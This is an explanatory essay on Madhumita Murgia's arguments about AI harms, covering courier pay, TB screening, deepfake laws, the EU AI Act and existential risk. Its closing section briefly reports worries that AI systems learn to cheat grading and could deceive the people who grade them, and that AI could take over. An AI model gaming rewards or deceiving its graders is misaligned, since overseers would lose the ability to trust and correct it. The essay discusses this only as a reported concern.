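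Her account is the only evidence here, and it does not show whether the forecasts were accurate. She gave no figures for pregnancies before and after the project, and a better road would not by itself prevent pregnancies. Here too, better code would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast would have achieved nothing without a service to act on it. The state had still collected intimate data about poor girls.

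### UberCheats and the courier's missing miles

Armin Samii, a computer scientist in Pittsburgh, worked as an Uber Eats courier and discovered by accident that the app was underpaying him. He couldn't find a human at the company to show the error to. In 2020 he built UberCheats, a tool that let other couriers check their pay.

According to Data & Society, the tool uses the GPS coordinates in a courier's Uber Eats receipts to work out how far the courier travelled, then subtracts the mileage Uber claimed for the trip. In a hypothetical case, an app pays $1 a mile and records a five-mile ride as four miles. The courier sees $4 for a four-mile job and has no reason to complain, but he loses $20 over 20 such rides. One wrong receipt could be a glitch, but if many couriers find errors and nearly all favour the company, chance is an unlikely explanation.

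Samii's case shows what is different about algorithmic management, in which software instead of a manager assigns work and sets pay. Murgia told Vieira that an ordinary employee signs a contract and knows what the job pays. A courier's rate may change with demand, and the company keeps the data behind it. So the courier cannot easily tell whether he has been underpaid, whether a job is worth taking or which hours would earn him more. Couriers who wanted to bargain as a group would have the same problem, because only the company can see what all of them earn. Murgia adds that many couriers are migrants with few other options. They do value the freedom to choose their hours, and some learn small tricks to get better jobs from the app.

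UberCheats provided some of this missing information, but only about distance. It could not show how Uber's app set its rates or why one courier got a job and another did not. It also depended on coordinates that Uber supplied. Samii never learned whether the underpayment was a mistake or deliberate.

Better code would have prevented part of the harm to couriers, unlike in Amsterdam and Salta, because measuring a route correctly is not hard. But the couriers still would not have known how the app calculated their pay, and most could not have written a program to find out.

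### How low are the downsides of tuberculosis screening?

Murgia regularly contrasts these failures with one hopeful case. Dr Ashita Singh works in rural Maharashtra, in western India, at a clinic that serves about a million people, most of them from indigenous communities. Tuberculosis is curable and common there, but people die because nobody diagnoses them. Singh is helping to train and test software that checks chest X-rays for signs of the disease. Vans could carry it to villages that have no doctor.

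Murgia told Intelligence Squared that "the downsides are pretty low" when software checks people for illness. If it wrongly flags a healthy person, at least someone will examine them. If it misses a case, the patient would probably not have known anyway.

To test this, suppose that a van screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have tuberculosis, using software with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the sick) and 70% specificity (it clears 70% of the healthy). In 2014 the World Health Organization set these percentages as the minimum for a test used to decide who needs further examination, and 95% and 80% as the preferred levels.

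| Software and share of people with tuberculosis | Cases found | Cases missed | Healthy people sent for more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard, 1% | 90 | 10 | 2,970 |
| Preferred standard, 1% | 95 | 5 | 1,980 |
| Minimum standard, 5% | 450 | 50 | 2,850 |

In the first row, the software flags 3,060 people to find 90 cases, so about one in 34 of them is ill. Where the disease is more common, as in the last row, about one in seven of the people flagged is ill.

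Murgia is right about the missed cases if the alternative is no screening, since ten missed cases are far better than a hundred. Her argument is weaker for a patient who has a cough and could have reached a clinic. A false all-clear may lead that person to stay at home, where they could get worse and infect their family.

Murgia is too quick to dismiss the false alarms. Nearly 3,000 healthy people need a second test, and some will lose a day's wages or travel a long way to get it. If the laboratory cannot keep up, the 90 who are ill must wait in the same queue. If staff skip the second test and treat everyone the software flags, healthy people will take months of antibiotics they don't need. How much harm the false alarms do depends on the clinic, as we would expect from her own central claim.

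Three months later she set a much stricter standard, asking Hendrix why anyone would release a diagnostic system without being sure it would not kill people. No screening test could meet that standard, because every test misses some cases. A more workable rule would compare the software's harm with what happens to the same patients without it.

### What the knee-pain study found

Murgia's other medical example is software that detects what doctors miss. Black patients in the United States often report more knee pain than doctors would expect from their X-rays, and doctors have tended to blame causes outside the knee. Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and AI researcher at Berkeley, helped train software on knee images and the patients' own reports of pain. Murgia told Hendrix that the software predicted Black patients' pain much better than doctors did, and that researchers could now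 look for what is "biologically different" about their knees.

The paper, *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021), supports the first part. The standard grade that radiologists give an X-ray accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the software's score accounted for 43%. The second part goes too far. The researchers showed that X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard grade overlooks, but not that Black people's knees differ by nature. Heavy work, old injuries or poor care could all cause such damage, and the software also helped to explain the greater pain of poorer and less educated patients.

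The study still fits Murgia's argument about agency. If the researchers had trained the software to copy radiologists' grades, it would have learned to miss the same damage the radiologists missed. They got a better result because they relied on patients' own reports of pain. Amsterdam, by contrast, used police records to judge the boys on its lists and barely consulted their mothers.

### Are human experts worth protecting if machines are better?

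In July 2024, Murgia told Patel that AI is "good enough" as a starting point but "never going to be as good as the best of us". She said the best journalists and consultants say surprising things and connect facts that others have not, and that AI lacks that kind of reasoning and creativity.

This view is now out of date. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that leading specialists had failed to prove for decades, and such proofs need the kind of unexpected connection that she thought only people could make. Mathematics is a special case because anyone can check a finished proof, whereas a reporter must also persuade a frightened source to talk. But on her own evidence, "never" was too strong even in 2024. She had told Vieira that Mia, a British program that reads breast scans, was as good as the best radiologist in the country, and the knee software had predicted pain better than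 doctors did.

Her case for accountability holds even if machines are no worse than people. Even if ProKid+ had predicted robberies perfectly, someone would still have had to decide whether police should visit a child who had not committed one, and defend that decision to the child's mother. A forecast about a person also differs from a proof because acting on the forecast can change the outcome.

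Human contact is a separate reason to keep people involved. Murgia told Intelligence Squared that patients value a doctor who can break bad news and help them cope with it. But not every doctor has a good manner, and she remembered a GP who left her cold when giving her the happy news that she was pregnant. She also asked Hendrix whether care from a person might become a luxury, with software for everyone else. Better software would not remove that worry, and might even make it easier for a health service to stop paying for doctors' time.

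Singh sees the software as one more tool, like an X-ray machine, that supports her own judgement. That idea of the expert's role has to change if the software becomes clearly better than the doctor on duty at reading X-rays, because a doctor who overrules it will then often make the diagnosis worse. The doctor would still need to notice what the X-ray cannot show, explain the result and arrange treatment, and the clinic would still have to answer for mistakes. Murgia's worry about firms that stop training beginners would also still apply, since people who have never done the work will find it hard to tell when the software has failed.

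## Regulation and what ordinary people can demand

If institutions cause most of the harm, as Murgia argues, rules for institutions should prevent much of it. In June 2024 a reader of Esquire asked her whether governments would regulate AI by law or rely on ethical codes. She replied that companies had written "dozens and dozens" of voluntary codes in about five years, much as social media firms had set their own terms of service. In her view a company driven by profit cannot define what is ethical. She wanted the law to set limits on systems that affect someone's health, job or mortgage, or decide whether they get bail. She added that even the companies agree that regulation is needed.

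Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can welcome regulation and still lobby to weaken it. Murgia told Tammy Haddad on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that companies had lobbied hard over the EU's AI Act. She still called the act a good starting point, though "not a perfect law". She also thought governments were wrong to feel shut out by the technology's complexity. A regulator can measure the harm a system does without understanding its code, and laws against sex and race discrimination already exist.

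### Matching the caution to the cost of a mistake

Murgia told Hendrix that companies can use AI to brainstorm or summarise a meeting, because mistakes there do little harm. She said they should keep it out of decisions that deeply affect a person until they know how to audit it.

The risks of facial recognition depend on how it is used. Karl Ricanek, an American researcher, developed an early version for the US Navy. He knew his software was worse at recognising women and people of colour, but it was an experiment and a wrong match hurt nobody. Ten or fifteen years later, police were using the technology on the street with the same flaws. Ricanek told Murgia he feared that a mistaken match, in the heat of the moment, could get someone hurt, and he now favours regulation.

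The rule leaves out consent. LSE's *Book review* (2024) objected that the book treats facial recognition as an invasion of privacy but doesn't mention consent when it accepts software that uses patients' X-rays. Weighing the harm of an error doesn't settle whether consent is needed, since a perfectly accurate camera would still identify people who never agreed to be identified.

Murgia also admitted to Hendrix that "we don't know how to audit the outcomes" and said that the science of auditing needs much more investment. If a bank's software rejects 30% of women and 20% of men, for example, an auditor can count the rejections without opening the software. But the auditor can't judge whether they were fair without knowing how many of the rejected people would have repaid, and nobody knows that because they never got a loan. Software that reads medical scans is easier to audit because later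 tests usually show who was ill. Murgia told Vieira that anyone can look up the error rates of the breast-scan reader Mia, so her rule would not keep all AI out of hospitals.

Auditors also need access. Murgia told Haddad that competition had made AI companies publish less of their research, and that outsiders with no stake in a product are most likely to find its faults. She leans towards openness but does not think every system should be open source.

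The AI Act turns a similar rule into law. Its strictest duties, which include testing, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists employment, education, essential services, policing and justice among the areas covered, which are close to the examples Murgia gave Esquire. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment that delayed them by up to 16 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Murgia would keep such systems out of use until someone could audit them, whereas the EU lets organisations use them before the rules take effect.

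### Deepfakes: what the victims needed

Murgia's strongest case for regulation is her deepfake chapter, because the victims can do so little for themselves. She told Vieira that the culprits are often men the victim knows, such as colleagues, who send a photograph of her to a bot and get back a naked picture. Knowing the pictures were fake often did not help the women. They dreamed about the pictures, took medication for anxiety and left social media. Some changed their hair because they feared being recognised. Others got tattoos to have something about their bodies that nobody else knew.

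British police could do nothing at first because the pictures were not real. Early in 2024 a new law made it a crime to share such a picture without consent, but making one remained legal. Murgia did not expect the police to find every culprit. She compared removing the pictures from websites to whack-a-mole, because anyone can download one and post it again. She therefore wanted duties on platforms, and a watermark or other sign that a picture is fake.

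The watermark would do little for the women she interviewed, who suffered even though they knew the truth. It would help more against deception. Murgia told Haddad that people in India had dismissed genuine videos as deepfakes during the election, and that her own mother had believed a fake Elon Musk promoting day trading. Even then, a missing mark would not prove a video genuine, because people can remove marks or use software that does not add them.

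### Where the 98% and 99% come from

Murgia told Vieira that about 98% of deepfakes online are pornography, and that 99% of those show women. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* traces both figures to a 2023 report by Security Hero, a cybersecurity firm. The firm counted 95,820 deepfake videos and studied 85 channels and more than 100 websites. In 2019 another company, Deeptrace, found 14,678 deepfake videos. It reported that 96% were pornographic and that all of those showed women.

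The 98% covers only the public videos the firm found. Both companies searched deepfake forums and pornography sites, so a high share of pornography was likely. Neither could count pictures that men make with a bot and pass around privately, or phone scams that use a cloned voice. Murgia's wording, which covers all deepfakes online, is therefore too broad.

The finding that nearly all the victims are women is more secure, because later research using a different method supports it. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. However, only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Most of the others appeared only in search results, or on pages that showed their name and portrait beside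 a link to an undressing tool.

Murgia also said that most victims are ordinary women, not celebrities. Counts of public videos do not support this. In the 2019 study, 99% of the abuse on deepfake pornography sites targeted female entertainers. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) counted 43,000 videos of only 3,800 people on one site, or about eleven videos each. Ordinary women may still be the majority of all victims, because a man can humiliate a colleague without posting a video on a public website. The evidence for that has to come from interviews such as Murgia's or from surveys of victims.

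### What the law now does about deepfakes

Britain later went further than Murgia asked. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. Parliament approved the offence in 2025, but ministers brought it into force only after a scandal over sexualised pictures made with Grok, the chatbot on X, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026).

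A second law followed in April. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the law bans making and supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) adds that platforms must remove copies too, and that the government can create a "do not share" list to help them recognise reposted pictures. These measures directly address the whack-a-mole problem. But victims still have to report the picture first, and according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*, the lawyer Hanna Basha said many cannot find where to do so. She also asked why platforms should have 48 hours instead of 12.

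The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. It forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safeguards, so it can apply to general image generators (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026).

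Nine of the ten biggest nudification sites were still online on the first day of the EU's ban, Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that the country had not named an authority to enforce the ban. One day is too short to judge the ban, but fines may not deter small sites based outside Europe. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for the businesses that such sites depend on, including app stores, payment firms and web hosts. They also point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing an image.

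EU law now largely requires the watermark Murgia wanted. Since August 2026, it has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the marks.

### Ten questions and a quantum computer

Murgia wrote the ten questions for people who want to "use, protest or simply understand" AI, a phrase that Open Magazine's *A Manifesto for AI Users* quotes from her book. She modelled them on the DiVincenzo criteria, which she heard about from her husband, a quantum physicist. David DiVincenzo set out these requirements for a quantum computer in 2000, long before anyone had a practical one. The machine needs qubits (the quantum version of bits) that engineers can add in large numbers, set to a known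 starting state, keep stable for long enough, control with a full set of operations and measure one at a time. Those are the five criteria for computing. DiVincenzo added two for sending quantum information from place to place, which makes the seven Murgia remembered.

Murgia admired how short and lasting DiVincenzo's list of criteria for a quantum computer was. Builders have to care about those criteria because a quantum computer that fails one will not work properly, but an AI product can fail all ten of Murgia's questions and still sell, so somebody other than its makers has to insist on answers.

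Murgia names about half of the questions in her talks. She asks what a fair wage is for data workers across the world, what we owe the writers, actors and musicians whose work trains AI, who oversees a system's decisions, how a person can appeal, and whether there is a human alternative. She also asks whether a system breaks any rule that its owner would apply to other devices. The table adapts the questions to four people and sets out the legal position in December 2026.

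| Who asks | What they could ask | What the law backs |
|---|---|---|
| A patient | Who tested this software, on whom, and will a doctor check my result? | Makers of medical devices must show that they are safe. The AI Act's extra duties start in August 2028. |
| A parent | Why is my child on this list, who decided, and how do we appeal? | EU law gives access to personal records, though police can withhold some. It bans predicting crime from profiling alone. |
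| A courier | How did the app set my pay, and can a person review it? | EU rules on platform work support both demands, once a country has adopted them. |
| A voter | Is this video real, and which decisions has my council given to software? | EU law requires labels on deepfakes. Amsterdam publishes a register of its algorithms by choice. |

The strongest general right is in the EU's data protection law. If software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can contest it and ask for a human to review it. An organisation might try to avoid this by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's top court partly closed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Britain loosened its version of the law in 2025 but kept the right to human review.

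Couriers have gained the most on paper. The EU's directive on platform work, which countries had to adopt by 2 December 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must explain automated decisions and answer a request for review within two weeks. Workers' representatives can also bring in an expert to examine the software, at the company's expense if the platform is large enough. Such an expert would have helped couriers who could not write a tool like UberCheats themselves, but the directive does not apply in Pittsburgh.

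Some of Murgia's questions come too late if a system should not exist at all. She told Publishers Weekly that people should also ask whether to allow software that predicts crime or selects who dies in a war. A better appeals process cannot settle that question, and voters have more say over it than the people the software identifies.

### Paying the people whose work trains AI

Murgia told Esquire that she reports on payment for creators and is also personally affected by it. The New York Times has sued OpenAI for using its articles, while her own employer, the Financial Times, has signed a deal with the company. She told Haddad that she saw the FT's decision "in an analytical way rather than an emotional way", reasoning that OpenAI had already taken the articles, so the paper might as well get paid for them. She did not know how anyone could put a price on decades of reporting. Publishers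 keep the terms secret, so it is hard to tell whether they charged too little.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. This was a limited victory for Murgia's principle, because the judge had ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal, and the company's liability came from downloading pirated copies. In the EU, creators can refuse to let companies copy their work for commercial AI training, but the law does not guarantee them a fee. A newspaper's deal with an AI company also does not necessarily pay its reporters.

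### Can questions move companies of this size?

A company can easily ignore one courier's question. Murgia describes companies with more money and data than many countries, and a checklist is unlikely to restrain them. She knows this, and when Esquire asked what gave her hope, she pointed to collective action, including the Hollywood strikes and the growth of gig workers' unions in Africa, Latin America and Asia.

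The 2023 Hollywood strikes show what a group can win. Writers stopped work for 148 days, and the studios agreed not to force them to use AI. Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Both groups had power because the studios could not replace them quickly. Kenyan data workers have much less power because a client can move the work abroad, and patients cannot strike.

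Legal rights work best when people act on them together. In 2023, drivers backed by a British union won an appeal in Amsterdam over Uber's automated decisions. The judges ordered the company to explain how software had contributed to some of the drivers' dismissals, and found that the human involvement it claimed was little more than symbolic. Each driver had a legal right to ask for an explanation, but few could have paid for such a case alone.

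Large buyers can also set conditions for a purchase. A hospital can refuse to buy a scanner program until the maker shows how often the program misses tumours in patients like the hospital's own. A city can require a right of appeal in a contract. Murgia's questions are probably more effective when a large buyer asks them than when a chatbot user does, because the seller loses money if it doesn't answer the buyer.

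None of this helps much where the government is the danger. Murgia told Intelligence Squared about Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, who found the app that police in Xinjiang used to watch Uyghur Muslims. Wang worked out which details it tracked, including contact with relatives abroad. She often wondered whether her work was worth the risk, but told Murgia that people who resist oppression are never as alone as they feel. Wang showed the world how the system operated, but her work gave the people under surveillance no way to appeal.

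### Why the book ends at the Vatican

Murgia came across Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI, on a podcast and phoned him out of curiosity. He had helped create the Rome Call, a set of principles for protecting human dignity that Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and a United Nations agency had signed. She later returned to Rome to see Jewish and Muslim leaders join the Pope in a declaration of their own. She told Haddad that she valued the meeting because a technology this powerful needs people whose incentives differ from those of companies.

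The ending is hard to reconcile with her case for law, since the Rome Call is a voluntary code and two of the signatories are profit-seeking companies. Murgia saw the same problem with the principles of a UN advisory group on AI that included Benanti. She told Haddad she did not know who would adopt them or how much force they would have while companies governed themselves. The Vatican meeting makes more sense as an argument about who should help write the rules than as a way of enforcing them.

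### Existential risk and the harms of today

In June 2024, Murgia complained to Hendrix that extinction gets more attention than present harms. She largely blamed the technology's creators, who tend to look past messy human problems, and said that society was avoiding basic questions of accountability as a result. Speaking to Haddad, she praised the American government for an executive order that dealt with present effects instead of a "futuristic Terminator scenario".

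Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. On average, people were already more concerned about the present harms.

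This is good evidence that readers can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence about Murgia's main targets, the people who build AI and the officials who regulate it, because their time and budgets are limited. Even for these groups, recent law gives her complaint only weak support. Britain and the EU acted on deepfakes while warnings about extinction grew louder. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives business competitiveness as the reason for postponing the EU's high-risk duties. Commercial pressure did more than fear of superintelligence to delay protection for job applicants and defendants.

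Murgia's phrase "a far future" has held up less well. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has long warned publicly of a substantial risk of an AI takeover. In November 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton both described the danger as near. Christiano worries that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to cheat the grading. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, thinks superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

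Their forecasts may be wrong, and a courier's lost wages are real either way. But if a system can learn to deceive the people who grade it, the weak auditing that Murgia described to Hendrix is a danger in both debates. An independent examiner with access to the system would help a patient today and anyone trying to prevent the takeover that Christiano fears.
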